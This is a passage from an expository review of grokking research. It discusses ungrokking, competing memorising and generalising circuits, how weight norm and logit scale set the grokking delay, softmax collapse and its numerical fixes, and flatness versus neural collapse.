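If memorising is more efficient than generalising below the critical training-set size, a network that has generalised should lose this ability when training continues on too little data. Varma and colleagues call this ungrokking. They trained networks on the full addition table and then on a small part of it. When that part was below a certain size, accuracy on the removed pairs fell from 100% to nearly zero, although the networks had once trained on those pairs and still fitted the remaining ones perfectly. The drop was steep and came at the same size for every strength of weight decay they tried, as the theory predicts. Nine other tasks, including some on permutations, gave broadly similar results.

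Ordinary forgetting usually happens when a network trains on new data that conflicts with the old. Here the network trained on no new examples, and all the remaining ones fit the rule it had learned.

Near the critical size, the two circuits should be about equally efficient, so the network might settle on either one or on a mixture. A mixture would produce semi-grokking, a late rise to an accuracy well below 100%. Varma and colleagues looked for semi-grokking in 200 runs with training sets of 1,500 to 2,050 pairs, slightly above their estimate of the critical size, and found at least six clear cases, one of which levelled off at 83%. Many other runs stayed at a middling accuracy for millions of steps before generalising fully. In one run with 1,532 pairs, held-out accuracy rose to about 55% after 8 million steps, stayed there for another 10 million, and then reached 100%. Varma and colleagues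 suspect that training had found a more efficient generalising circuit, and that some of the six cases would also have reached 100% with more training.

The two experiments give different estimates of the critical dataset size. A network trained from random weights reached about 70% accuracy with about 2,000 pairs, while a network that had already generalised reached the same accuracy with 800 to 1,000. If efficiency alone decided the outcome, the starting point would not matter. Varma and colleagues conclude that the critical size is an oversimplified concept, because the starting weights and the course of training affect which circuits the network finds.

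### Do rival theories make the same predictions?

Varma and colleagues write that they know of no other explanation of grokking that has led to such surprising predictions and had them confirmed. They argue that Liu and colleagues' representation theory cannot explain semi-grokking, because in that theory a network generalises perfectly once it has enough data to determine the structure.

I think ungrokking is stronger evidence than semi-grokking against Liu and colleagues' representation theory. Their theory allows partial accuracy when the training set imposes only some of the equalities between embeddings, so an accuracy of 83% is not by itself a problem for it. Semi-grokking does not strictly follow from the efficiency theory either, because that theory allows a mixture but does not require one. But in Liu and colleagues' effective loss, removing training examples only removes some of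 the terms that pull sums of embeddings together. Embeddings that already satisfy every equality stay at zero loss, so nothing moves them. Their theory therefore predicts that a network keeps its structure when the dataset shrinks, whereas the efficiency theory predicts that the network can lose it.

### Finding the two circuits inside a network

The efficiency theory treats a circuit as anything that turns inputs into logits, without specifying where in the network it is. Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla (2023), in *A Tale of Two Circuits*, looked for competing groups of neurons. Their task was sparse parity. The input is 40 numbers, each 1 or −1, and the answer is the product of three of them, at positions the network has to discover. They trained a network with 1,000 hidden neurons on 1,000 examples. At intervals, they removed as many neurons as they could without changing any of the network's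 answers, starting with those with the smallest input weights, and counted the rest.

The network's answers depended on a large share of its neurons while it was memorising, but on only six or eight after it generalised. The weights of these few neurons were about average until shortly before the transition, when they began to grow rapidly while the other neurons' weights slowly decayed. A simple construction uses eight neurons, one for each combination of the three relevant inputs, and Merrill and colleagues also found a construction that needs six. Four would suffice in principle, but none of their five runs produced that solution. The absence of a four-neuron solution does not contradict the efficiency theory, because using fewer neurons does not guarantee a smaller weight norm.

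The timing fits a competition between two groups of neurons, but it does not show that the growth of one caused the decline of the other. In *To Grok or Not to Grok*, Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023) separated the two groups more directly by including training answers that the network could only memorise. They trained fully connected networks with 500 hidden neurons on half of the table for addition modulo 97, and replaced 35% of the training answers with random ones that did not follow the rule.

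Without weight decay, the networks did both. They fitted nearly all the training labels, including the false ones, and were also right about nearly all the held-out pairs. To find out which neurons did what, Doshi and colleagues measured how far each neuron's weights were concentrated on a few frequencies. If $\tilde{U}_f$ is the strength of frequency $f$ in one set of weights, their measure is

$$\mathrm{IPR} = \frac{\sum_f |\tilde{U}_f|^4}{\left(\sum_f |\tilde{U}_f|^2\right)^2}.$$

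This measure is high for a neuron that follows a single wave, as in the Fourier circuit, and low for one whose weights have no regular pattern. The neurons fell into two groups, one with high values and one with low.

Removing neurons one by one, starting with those with the lowest values, made the network stop reproducing the false labels, while its accuracy on held-out pairs and correctly labelled training pairs stayed high. When removal started with the highest values, held-out accuracy fell and the network still reproduced the false labels. Memorising and generalising circuits can therefore operate at the same time in different neurons of the same network.

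Weight decay changed the balance between them.

| Weight decay | Accuracy on training labels | Held-out accuracy | Answers for falsely labelled pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | near 100% | near 100% | nearly all false |
| 5 | between 70% and 90% | near 100% | some false, some true |
| 15 | about 65% | near 100% | true |
| 20 | about 65%, then falls to chance | near 100%, then falls to chance | true until the collapse |

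At a weight decay of 15, the network gives the true answer even for training pairs with false labels. With regularisation, the network first generalises while still fitting the false labels, and only later stops fitting them. So a network can generalise before it discards what it has memorised. The cleanup phase described by Nanda and colleagues, in which held-out accuracy rises as the remains of memorisation disappear, may therefore be typical only where those remains are strong enough to change the answers to held-out pairs.

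Two details limit the comparison with the efficiency theory. Doshi and colleagues used squared error, and with cross-entropy the networks needed much more regularisation to resist false labels. They also found that stronger weight decay let networks generalise from less data, although under the theory the critical dataset size should not depend on weight decay. But those runs lasted only 2,000 steps, so a network that would have generalised later was counted as one that only memorised. Stronger weight decay could therefore have reduced the amount of data that networks appeared to need just by speeding up training.

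### Predicting when the delay begins

The efficiency theory assumes the difference in learning speed. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, measured the two speeds and used them to predict how large a network must be before it shows a delay. They trained small transformers of many sizes on half of the table for division modulo a prime. They measured generalisation time as the number of passes through the data needed to reach 99% held-out accuracy. For memorisation time, they gave the same number of examples random labels and counted the passes needed to fit 99% of them.

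A network can be large enough to memorise its training set and still generalise without grokking. Song and Ye found that their transformers could store about 0.785 bits per parameter. For division modulo 113, the training set has 6,328 examples, and storing their answers takes about 43,000 bits, or 55,000 parameters. Networks well above this size still generalised without a delay. Memorising was possible in these networks but slower than finding the rule.

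Both times fall as the network grows, and the memorisation time falls faster. Across ten primes from 97 to 139, the network size at which the two curves cross was closely related to the size at which grokking began, with a rank correlation of 0.988. The start of grokking was defined as the smallest network with a delay in all ten runs. The crossing typically overestimated this size by about 48%.

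That error may come from using random labels. A partly learned rule can help a network fit its real training set, but not random labels. If the network fits the real data sooner, a delay can appear before the two measured times cross. The prediction is also not fully independent of the delay, because the generalisation time comes from ordinary runs in which the network may already have memorised its data. In the larger networks, this time partly measures the delay it is supposed to predict.

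Song and Ye then fitted a formula to each time:

$$T_{\mathrm{gen}} \propto p^{-0.45}N^{-1.11}, \qquad T_{\mathrm{mem}} \approx 2.94\,e^{15.5f},$$

where $p$ is the prime, $N$ the number of parameters, and $f$ the share of the network's capacity that the dataset would fill. For very large networks $f$ approaches zero, so the memorisation time levels off at about three passes while the generalisation time keeps falling. The formulas therefore predict grokking only in a band of intermediate sizes. The band narrows as the prime grows and closes at about 168, beyond which no network of any size should grok consistently.

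Experiments with larger primes partly confirmed this. No network size gave a delay in all ten runs at 193, 197 or 199, but five cases at 173, 181 and 191 grokked consistently despite being above the predicted limit of 168. The 95% interval for the limit is 149 to 193, so these cases are compatible with the formulas, but they show that 168 is not a sharp boundary.

### More data and faster learning

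Lee and No (2026), in *Slower Generalization, Faster Memorization*, found a task where more data speeds up generalisation only up to a point. Under the efficiency theory, we might expect the speed-up to continue, because more data makes the generalising circuit relatively more efficient. Lee and No trained transformers to take two strings of five DNA letters and produce the 6 × 6 table of scores that a standard alignment method computes from them. The networks reached high held-out accuracy in the fewest training steps with an intermediate amount of data, and needed more steps with larger datasets. In a comparison task, multiplying three-digit numbers, learning became faster with more data and then stayed about equally fast.

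To measure how much the network memorised, So and colleagues added four random bits to the answer of each training example. The rule cannot predict these bits, so the network has to memorise them. With larger datasets, the network fitted the whole score table before it memorised the four bits. Early in training, its accuracy on the training tables was roughly the sum of its held-out accuracy and its accuracy on the random bits. This suggests that the network learned the rule and memorised examples at the same time, and that both helped it fit the training set. A partly learned rule can therefore speed up fitting, which supports the explanation above for why Song and Ye's prediction is too high.

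So and colleagues attribute part of the slowdown to chance patterns in small datasets. They studied cellular automata, in which each cell in a row is updated from its own value and those of its two neighbours. For one rule, no single cell's value helps predict the output if all inputs are equally likely. A small random sample still contains slight correlations between individual cells and the output. These give training an early direction, but they fade as the sample grows. Networks generalised sooner when such correlations were deliberately added to their training data, even when tested on data without them. This effect is on how quickly training finds a rule, which the efficiency of the finished circuit does not determine.

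On modular arithmetic, more data did shorten training throughout the range that Kataria (2026), in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, tested. He set up 384 combinations of task, network width, share of the table used for training, learning rate and weight decay. Of the 356 runs that finished, 297 generalised within 150,000 steps, and for these he fitted the number of steps needed to reach 95% held-out accuracy:

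$$T_{\mathrm{grok}} \propto H^{-0.27}\,D^{-2.04}\,\eta^{-0.50}\,\lambda^{-0.64}.$$

Here $H$ is the width, $D$ the share of the table, $\eta$ the learning rate and $\lambda$ the weight decay. The formula accounts for 73% of the variance in the logarithm of the time to generalise. Doubling the training data makes the network generalise about four times faster, while doubling its width makes it generalise only 1.2 times faster.

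The exponents for learning rate and weight decay provide a rough check on the efficiency theory. If the time depended only on how long AdamW takes to shrink the memorised weights by a fixed factor, it would be proportional to $1/(\eta\lambda)$, and both exponents would be −1. The observed exponents are similar to each other but closer to −0.5, so shrinkage alone does not determine the time.

Kataria also proposes a sharp threshold at a weight decay of about 1, below which models would not generalise however long they trained. His own counts do not support this. Even if every run that failed to generalise had a weight decay below 1, at least 64% of the completed runs in that range still generalised, and the rest may have needed more than 150,000 steps. The formula also cannot hold near a critical dataset size. By the formula, reducing the training share from 30% to 12% should make training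 about 6.5 times longer, but Varma and colleagues' transformers needed millions of steps at 12%.

### Generalisation with a rising norm

The efficiency theory depends on weight decay, but some networks grok without it. Varma and colleagues call this the biggest limitation of their explanation. They suggest that gradient descent itself also favours efficient circuits, but more weakly than weight decay does. That would explain why grokking without weight decay is possible but slow, though they did not test this suggestion.

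*When Data Falls Short* (Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi, 2025) extends this objection using distillation, in which one network, the student, learns partly from the output probabilities of another, the teacher. The teacher had already grokked arithmetic modulo 113, and the student learned the same operation modulo 107 from 20% of the table. The student did not generalise within 30,000 steps without the teacher, but with it generalised quickly, even without weight decay and while its weight norm was rising. Singh and colleagues conclude that neither weight decay nor a falling norm is essential for grokking, and that distillation makes grokking possible below the critical dataset size.

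Their first conclusion holds for networks trained with a teacher, but it weakens the theory less than it seems to. A network is more efficient when it needs less norm to produce a given logit, so its total norm can rise while it becomes more efficient, provided that its logits grow fast enough. The teacher's probabilities may also direct the student towards a general solution, and to memorise the training data the student would have to store a set of probabilities for each example instead of a single answer. Experiments that hold the weight norm fixed are a more direct test.

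The second conclusion depends on what counts as the critical dataset size. Twenty per cent of the table modulo 107 is about 2,290 pairs, while Varma and colleagues put the critical size for a slightly larger table below 1,500. Their runs in this range also needed millions of steps, so 30,000 steps were too few to show whether a network without a teacher would eventually generalise. Distillation greatly shortened training, but Singh and colleagues did not show that it overcomes a limit set by the relative efficiency of the circuits.

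### Generalisation that does not last

Another objection comes from training much longer. *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (Prakash and Martin, 2026) reports that networks that had generalised later lost much of their held-out accuracy on the same dataset, while training accuracy stayed at 100%. Ungrokking does not explain this, because the training set had not become smaller. On addition modulo 113, average held-out accuracy fell from 97% to 68%. A network trained on 1,000 images of handwritten digits fell to about 50% after 10 million steps. Both results are well above chance, which is below 1% for addition and 10% for the digits, so the networks had kept much of what they had learned, although the abstract describes the collapse as a return to chance.

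On the digits, the collapse fits the efficiency theory fairly well. It was large without weight decay, which in the theory is what keeps a memorising circuit from growing, and slight with a small amount of decay. The addition network is harder to explain. Prakash and Martin compared its weights before and after accuracy fell from 100% to 60%, and found the same three frequencies in both. The component at the strongest frequency had grown about sevenfold in the logits averaged over all pairs. But that frequency's share of the total in the embeddings had fallen from 44% to 4%.

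The network had apparently kept its generalising circuit, but something else had grown even more and was changing the answers to many held-out pairs. Prakash and Martin found a few extremely large weights in the collapsed networks and think these cause the damage, but they did not test whether removing them would restore accuracy. Whatever the cause, a generalising circuit that is more efficient than memorising should have remained dominant if weight decay was acting on both. The efficiency theory can explain why a network moves to such a circuit, but it does not guarantee that the network keeps using it.

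### Final accuracy or only timing

When the training set is well above the critical dataset size, competition mainly affects timing. The generalising circuit should end up dominant, and stronger weight decay makes this happen sooner without changing the final accuracy. Near the critical size, the balance between the circuits can also determine the final accuracy. A semi-grokked network at 83% accuracy would presumably do better if its memorising circuit were weaker, but only up to the accuracy its generalising circuit would achieve alone.

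Memorising can also produce some correct answers through mirrored pairs, where a held-out example is a training example with its inputs swapped. Before Merrill and colleagues' transformer grokked addition, its held-out accuracy was about what mirrored pairs alone would give. On division, where the order of the inputs matters, its accuracy was near zero. Mirrored pairs probably don't explain the excess accuracy on $S_3$, because they would give the wrong answer for 18 of the 30 ordered pairs of different permutations.

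Competition can, however, affect the size of the excess. In Liu and colleagues' toy model, a held-out pair that counts towards predicted accuracy gives the decoder the same input as a training pair that the network has fitted, so memorised leftovers cannot make the network get it wrong. They can cause errors on the other held-out pairs, which are the ones that could produce an excess. A network might therefore have a decoder circuit that handles many of these other pairs, but show little excess until the leftovers have faded.

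Training for longer in Liu and colleagues' experiment could test this. If true accuracy on $S_3$ kept rising while the embeddings and predicted accuracy stayed the same, the decoder must have been changing. Removing the decoder's memorising neurons, as Doshi and colleagues did, would show whether a generalising circuit existed before the extra training or formed during it.

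## Weight norm, logit scale and flatness

In the efficiency theory, a circuit is more efficient if it needs less weight norm to produce the same logits. In an older account, *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) gave weight norm a more direct role. They proposed that a network generalises only when its weight norm lies in a certain range, and that the grokking delay is the time weight decay needs to shrink a norm that is too large into that range.

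### An L and a U

Omnigrok trained networks at many fixed weight norms, rescaling the weights after every step, and recorded the final losses. The training loss is high at very small norms, then falls and stays close to zero at larger ones, so its plot against the norm looks like an L. The held-out loss looks like a U, with its lowest point at a norm $w_c$. Above $w_c$, a network can fit its training data in many ways that fail on held-out data.

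A network that starts far above $w_c$ soon finds one of these ways. The gradient then almost vanishes, and weight decay is the main force left. If it shrinks the weights at a rate $\gamma$ per step, a network with initial norm $w_0$ reaches $w_c$ after

$$t = \frac{1}{\gamma}\ln\frac{w_0}{w_c}$$

steps. With AdamW, a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 1, $\gamma$ is 0.001, so a network that starts at twice $w_c$ needs about 700 steps. With a weight decay of 0.1 it needs about 7,000.

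Liu, Michaud and Tegmark tested this on a small network trained to imitate another. When they doubled its starting weights, the time to fit the training set did not depend on weight decay, while the time to generalise was inversely proportional to it. When they halved the starting weights, the network generalised quickly at every weight decay. A transformer learning addition modulo 113 showed roughly the same inverse relation, although Kataria's later fit across many settings gave a weaker one. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark also produced grokking on handwritten digits, film reviews and molecules by enlarging the starting weights and using small training sets. The molecule network grokked without weight decay, which the formula cannot explain. They suppose that training also tends to shrink weights in some other way.

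Arithmetic tasks can produce grokking without enlarged weights because the norm a network needs depends on its representation. A decoder for $p$ symbols has to distinguish on the order of $p$ sums if the embeddings are evenly spaced, but has to store on the order of $p^2$ pairs if they are random, which takes a larger norm. If a network memorises first, its norm therefore grows beyond what suits good embeddings and has to shrink again. When Liu, Michaud and Tegmark held a transformer's weight norm at 0.8 times its initial value, training and held-out accuracy rose almost together.

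### Grokking while the norm rises

Several networks have grokked without their weight norm falling. *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* (2023) describes a two-layer network that grokked modular arithmetic without weight decay while its norm increased. The norm also rose in the distilled networks of Singh and colleagues. Golechha reported similar behaviour on handwritten digits in 2024, according to Chou and colleagues, though with a modified loss, and grokking on digits is itself disputed.

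So a falling norm is not necessary for grokking. It could still matter in networks that use weight decay, where a falling norm and generalisation do occur together. Manir and Rupa compared five networks of the same width and found that the root-mean-square weight at the moment of grokking was always close to 0.022, even though the networks took very different times to grok. But the causation could run either way. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) points out that a network's weights may shrink because it has found a general solution that works with smaller weights. Testing this requires setting the norm directly and measuring how the delay changes.

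### Holding the norm fixed

Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026), in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, did this with fully connected networks on modular addition. They first let the networks train freely. On addition modulo 59, the weight norm at grokking stayed between 54.8 and 56.4 whether the training set contained 30% or 65% of the addition table. It fell from 63 to 49 as they made weight decay ten times stronger, so even here there was no single critical norm.

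They then repeated the training with the total weight norm clamped. After each step, they multiplied all the weights by the same factor to return the norm to a chosen multiple of its usual value at grokking. The optimiser could still change how the norm was distributed across layers.

| Held norm, as a multiple of the usual norm at grokking | Median steps to 90% held-out accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0.85 | 1,492 |
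| 1.00 | 4,077 |
| 1.15 | 13,426 |
| 1.30 | 27,925 |

The networks generalised at every norm, so they had no threshold to cross, but the norm greatly affected how long they took. If $\rho$ is the multiple in the first column, the number of steps grew as $e^{7.64\rho}$ between $\rho = 0.85$ and $\rho = 1.25$, so each increase of 0.1 roughly doubled it. Four table sizes between $p = 41$ and $p = 71$ gave nearly the same exponent. If training had stopped at 20,000 steps, none of the networks in the last row would have generalised, and a high norm would have appeared to prevent generalisation.

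This explains the norm at which a free network groks. As weight decay lowers the norm, generalisation gets faster, until it is fast enough to happen before the norm falls much further. The effect also depends on keeping the norm high. Rescaling the weights once and then letting training continue freely changed the time to generalise by a factor of only 1.2, because the norm soon drifted back.

*What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* attributes grokking instead to the effective learning rate, the size of each step relative to the size of the weights, which rises as the weights shrink. In the clamped networks, this rate cannot explain most of the difference in training time between the top and bottom rows of the table. Going from the top row to the bottom one lowers the effective learning rate by about a third and lengthens training by a factor of 19, yet an eightfold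 increase in the learning rate shortened training by a factor of only 1.7 to 3.2.

### From weight norm to logit scale

Rescaling the weights also rescales the logits. A ReLU unit satisfies $\mathrm{ReLU}(sz) = s\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$ for any positive $s$, so if we multiply all the weights by $s$, each layer multiplies its output by another factor of $s$. A network with $L$ such layers and no bias terms therefore has

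$$f(s\theta; x) = s^L f(\theta; x).$$

When the logits are a homogeneous function of the weights of degree $L$, multiplying every weight by $c$ multiplies the logits by $c^L$. With three layers, raising the weight norm by 15% in this way multiplies the logits by $1.15^3 \approx 1.52$. This does not change any answer, so logit scale alone cannot make a network more accurate than its embeddings predict. It can only affect what the network learns next, by changing the loss and its gradient.

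Clamping changes both the norm and the logits, so it can't show which of them causes the delay. Truong (2026), in *What Does the Weight Norm Control in Grokking?*, separated them by dividing the logits by a constant, the temperature, before computing the loss. The temperature is not a weight, so it changes the logit scale without changing the norm. Each row below gives the medians for 12 networks on addition modulo 59, with the norm clamped throughout.

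| Held norm | Temperature | Logit scale at grokking | Steps to fit the training set | Steps to generalise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1.0 | 23.9 | 175 | 3,675 |
| 1.15 | 1.0 | 34.3 | 175 | 12,600 |
| 1.15 | 1.3 | 26.5 | 175 | 6,825 |
| 1.15 | 1.5 | 23.1 | 175 | 4,700 |
| 1.15 | 1.7 | 20.9 | 200 | 3,450 |

The higher norm multiplied the logit scale by 1.44, close to the 1.52 expected from three layers. The match can't be exact because these networks have bias terms and a smoother version of ReLU. Raising the temperature removed most of the delay caused by the higher norm. Truong estimated by interpolation that the reduction was 83% at the temperature where the logit scale matched the first row, and 89% on addition modulo 97. The time to fit the training set hardly changed, so the higher temperature did not simply speed up training.

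The norm still has some effect of its own. At a matched logit scale, networks with the higher norm took about 40% longer than the baseline to generalise modulo 59, and about 25% longer modulo 97. Truong also combined four norms with three temperatures and found that logit scale alone accounted for 97% of the variance in the logarithm of the time to generalise. That figure is weaker evidence than the temperature experiment, because he measured the logit scale at the moment of grokking, when it partly depends on how training has gone.

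Another objection is that rescaling the weights thousands of times disrupts training. To check, Truong copied networks that had already memorised their training sets and clamped each copy at a different norm. Copies held at their current norm needed another 7,200 steps, while copies held 15% higher needed another 24,162. Both groups went through the same kind of rescaling, so the difference must come from the norm.

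### Where the effect weakens

The link between norm and logits depends on the architecture. Many transformers contain normalisation layers, which rescale the hidden features to a standard size, so the scale of the weights before such a layer has no effect on the output. In a transformer of this kind, Truong and colleagues found that the total norm at grokking varied widely, and only the norm of the readout stayed nearly constant. Clamping the readout's norm above its usual value at most doubled the delay. For these networks, I think the effective learning rate is a better candidate for explaining the delay, since weight norm mostly changes the relative size of the steps.

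Without normalisation layers, the transformer was even more sensitive than the fully connected network, with an exponent of about 15 instead of 7.6. A possible reason is that its output depends on products of more weight matrices, so its logits grow faster with the norm. The logits in Truong's temperature experiment do not fit this explanation well, because the transformer with the higher norm took 13 times longer than the baseline even though its logit scale at grokking was lower, 165 against 208. Raising the temperature to 1.7 cut the time from 16,112 steps to 3,462, so logit scale evidently matters in this network too, but its value at grokking does not predict the delay well.

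Squared error sets target values for the outputs, so a network gains nothing by making them ever larger. Under this loss, raising the weight norm by 15% hardly changed the output scale but still multiplied the time to generalise by 1.7 to 1.9, compared with 3.4 under cross-entropy. Truong leaves open what causes this remaining effect.

The effect of weight decay also depends on the task. On sparse parity, Truong and colleagues could reproduce the effect of a high clamp just by weakening weight decay, but in modular addition no strength of weight decay produced the slow, high-norm states that the clamp did.

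### Logits too large for the computer

Without a clamp or weight decay, nothing stops the logits from growing. Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, argue that this growth both delays generalisation and can end it altogether. Once a homogeneous network classifies every training example correctly, it can lower its loss by moving its weights $\theta$ a little further in the direction they already point:

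$$f((1+\alpha)\theta; x) = (1+\alpha)^L f(\theta; x), \qquad \alpha > 0.$$

They call this naïve loss minimisation, because the loss falls without the network learning anything new. In their networks, the updates soon lined up with this direction, with a cosine similarity of up to 0.9 in the output layer, so most of each step in that layer went into scaling.

Eventually the logits become too large for the computer's arithmetic. To avoid huge numbers, software subtracts the largest logit from all the others before it computes the softmax. The correct answer then contributes $e^0 = 1$ to the sum, and the other answers together contribute $e^{-m}$, where $m$ is the margin:

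$$m = f_y - \log\sum_{k \ne y} e^{f_k}.$$

Single-precision numbers, the usual kind, have about seven significant digits. According to *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy* (Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen, 2026), the computer rounds $1 + e^{-m}$ to exactly 1 once the margin $m$ exceeds about 16.6 in single precision, or 36.7 in double precision. For example, the logits 9, −9 and −9 have a margin of 17.3 when the first answer is correct. The true loss is about $3 \times 10^{-8}$, but standard software in single precision returns zero for both the loss and the gradient for the correct logit.

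Prieto and colleagues call this softmax collapse. They trained fully connected networks on addition modulo 113 without weight decay. With large training sets, held-out accuracy began to rise but stopped when collapse set in, which happened later in double precision. With 40% of the addition table, collapse came before held-out accuracy had improved. When they cut off the gradient for the correct answers at step 6,000 in a network that was generalising normally, it stopped improving. This is good evidence that lost gradients can prevent generalisation, whatever the network would otherwise have learned.

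They proposed two remedies. The first, StableMax, replaces the exponential in the softmax with a function that grows only linearly:

$$s(x) = \begin{cases} x + 1 & \text{if } x \ge 0, \\ 1/(1-x) & \text{if } x < 0. \end{cases}$$

With StableMax, the same kind of network grokked without weight decay, and its norm rose substantially as it did so. The delay was still there. The second remedy, ⊥Grad, removes the part of the gradient that points along the weights:

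$$\nabla_{\perp}\mathcal{L} = \nabla\mathcal{L} - \frac{\theta^{\top}\nabla\mathcal{L}}{\theta^{\top}\theta}\,\theta.$$

This removed the delay. A transformer learning subtraction modulo 113 reached 100% held-out accuracy within 400 steps without first overfitting. On addition, ⊥Grad was also faster than the best weight decay they tried.

The two remedies separate timing from final accuracy quite well. Rounding errors can stop a network from ever generalising, and preventing them raises its final accuracy, whereas scaling mainly delays generalisation. But ⊥Grad does not show whether the logits or the norm cause the delay, because small steps at right angles to the weights leave the norm almost unchanged, much as clamping it does.

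In these networks, dividing the logits by a temperature as high as 100,000 only postponed the collapse, because the logits could keep growing. The clamp prevented that growth in Truong's experiments. The remedies do not always help. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, StableMax lowered accuracy from 69.3% to 65.9%, while ⊥Grad left it nearly unchanged.

StableMax changes the loss, so its success might owe something to the new loss function as well as to the missing rounding errors. Barron and colleagues kept ordinary cross-entropy and corrected only the arithmetic. They compute the gradient for the correct logit as

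$$g_y = -\frac{e^{-m}}{1 + e^{-m}},$$

which avoids subtracting two numbers that are almost equal. On addition modulo 31 with weight decay, average held-out accuracy at the end of training was 94.3% with standard cross-entropy, 97.3% with StableMax and 100% with the corrected version. Standard cross-entropy also reached 100% in double precision, so rounding was clearly the problem.

Their work also explains the sudden spikes in training loss that often accompany grokking. While nearly all the gradients round to zero, the running average by which Adam divides its steps shrinks. When a few examples slip back below the limit, their gradients become nonzero again, and dividing them by this tiny average makes the weights jump. In a network trained on $a^2 + b^2$ modulo 97 without weight decay, held-out accuracy had reached 61% when such a spike reduced it to 23%. With the corrected loss, accuracy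 rose to 85%, so rounding errors were not the only obstacle to reaching 100%.

Weight decay does limit the margin. Adam adds a small constant $\epsilon$ to the number it divides by, and the gradients shrink in proportion to $e^{-m}$ as the margin $m$ grows. Once the gradients are well below $\epsilon$, Adam's steps become too small to outweigh the decay, and the margin settles near $\log(1/\epsilon)$. For the common choice $\epsilon = 10^{-8}$ this is 18.4, which is slightly above the single-precision limit of 16.6.

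Rounding affects the clamping results as well. In the clamping study, the delay grew more slowly than the exponential law predicted when the norm was 30% above its usual value. Truong later repeated two settings in double precision, with norms 15% and 25% above usual. At 15%, the result was the same. At 25%, the law predicts generalisation after about 26,000 steps. The single-precision networks took about 25,000, but the double-precision ones had not generalised by 60,000. I would therefore not trust either the law or the apparent slowing of the delay's growth at norms much more than 15% above usual.

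### Flat solutions and clustered features

Solutions also differ in how sharply the loss curves around them. At a flat solution, small changes to the weights hardly raise the loss, and researchers have long associated flatness with good generalisation. *Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not* (Han, Adilova and colleagues, 2025) compares flatness with a measure of the representation to test which one generalisation needs.

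They measured flatness in the readout. If $w_s$ is the row of readout weights for class $s$, and $H_{s,s'}$ contains the second derivatives of the training loss with respect to rows $s$ and $s'$, then relative flatness is

$$\kappa = \sum_{s,s'} \langle w_s, w_{s'}\rangle\,\mathrm{Tr}(H_{s,s'}).$$

Despite the measure's name, a low value means a flat solution. The products of weights keep the measure the same if we double the readout weights and halve the features, a change that doesn't affect the network's output.

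Neural collapse is a pattern in the last hidden features (it has nothing to do with softmax collapse). The features of all training examples in a class gather at one point, and the points for different classes spread out as evenly as possible. For each pair of classes, Han and colleagues divided the average spread of the two classes by the squared distance between their centres, and then added up the results:

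$$\mathrm{NCC} = \sum_{a \ne b} \frac{\tfrac{1}{2}(S_a + S_b)}{\|m_a - m_b\|^2}.$$

Here $m_a$ is the mean feature vector of class $a$, and $S_a$ is the sum of the squared distances of the class's examples from that mean. A low value means tight, well-separated clusters.

In a transformer learning modular arithmetic, clusters began to form while the network was still memorising. Relative flatness stayed high until about the time generalisation began, then fell steeply. Han and colleagues tested for causes by changing the loss in image classification. When they rewarded loose clusters on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, neural collapse disappeared but validation accuracy was unaffected. When they rewarded sharp solutions instead, accuracy stayed around 60%, compared with 78% in ordinary training. On ImageNet-100, which has a hundred classes, rewarding sharp solutions gave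 38% instead of 43%. When they removed this reward partway through training, accuracy rose late, as in grokking.

The first result is convincing evidence that a network can generalise well without tightly clustered features. A network can therefore score poorly on this representation measure, as it can on RQI, and still perform well. The result does not test RQI itself, which concerns embeddings, and the interventions did not include arithmetic.

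I am less convinced that flatness is necessary. A network with relative flatness above 2,000, compared with about 2 after recovery, still classified 60% of images correctly among ten classes, so it had generalised a good deal. The experiment shows at most that very sharp solutions are less accurate. Logit scale is also a confounder. In a two-class network with a margin of 5, doubling the readout weights lowers $\kappa$ by a factor of about 37 without changing any answers. Growing logits therefore make a solution look flatter, and rewarding sharpness discourages the network from becoming confident. Han and colleagues note that their reward conflicts with cross-entropy for this reason, and they describe flatness as only "potentially necessary".

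They also proved that complete neural collapse leads to low relative flatness. Their upper bound on relative flatness shrinks exponentially as the readout weights grow, so the proof relies on the same growth in logits. The result helps explain why the two properties often appear together.

### Where training and held-out solutions overlap

Flatness describes the loss around one solution, whereas Tian and colleagues consider all the solutions at once. They define a dataset's low-loss region as the set of all weights whose loss on that dataset is below some threshold. The training examples and the held-out examples each have such a region, and a network generalises when its weights are in both. In grokking, training first reaches a part of the training region outside the held-out region, and only later reaches the overlap. The L and U curves are a simple version of this picture in which only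 the norm matters.

Tian and colleagues argue that the mismatch between the two regions is the root cause of grokking. The architecture and data determine the regions, while weight decay, learning rate and starting weights determine only the path through them. If the regions nearly coincide, no choice of training settings can produce a long delay.

Part of their evidence is that networks failed to generalise with the split that keeps mirrored pairs together. Loss spikes still occurred in those runs, and a few frequencies began to stand out in the weights, so neither reliably predicts grokking. Grokking gradually returned as Tian and colleagues lowered the share of mirrored pairs kept together from 100% towards 70%.

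Tian and colleagues also trained networks on $x^y$ modulo 1997 over a range of learning rates and weight decays, while increasing the maximum values of $x$ and $y$. As the dataset grew, the runs that only memorised disappeared, and more runs fitted the training and held-out examples at about the same time. They take this as an indirect sign that the regions were aligning. None of these runs grokked, so the experiment does not show a delay shrinking as the regions align.

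The mismatch is necessary almost by definition, because any network that fits its training set but fails on held-out examples has weights inside one region and outside the other. We cannot predict from this how long the network will stay there, and the clamping experiments show that the time can vary nineteenfold with the same data and architecture. The idea is more useful for explaining final accuracy, because if the two regions do not overlap, no change to the norm, the logits or the length of training will make the network generalise.

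## Slow features, fast readouts and delay without feature learning

How long a network stays outside the overlap depends on how fast training corrects the errors that matter for held-out examples. Some of these errors hardly affect the training loss, so training corrects them slowly or not at all. This can happen even in a model that only learns weights on fixed features. Its representation can't improve, but it can still start to generalise long after it has fitted its training data.

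### Directions missing from the training data

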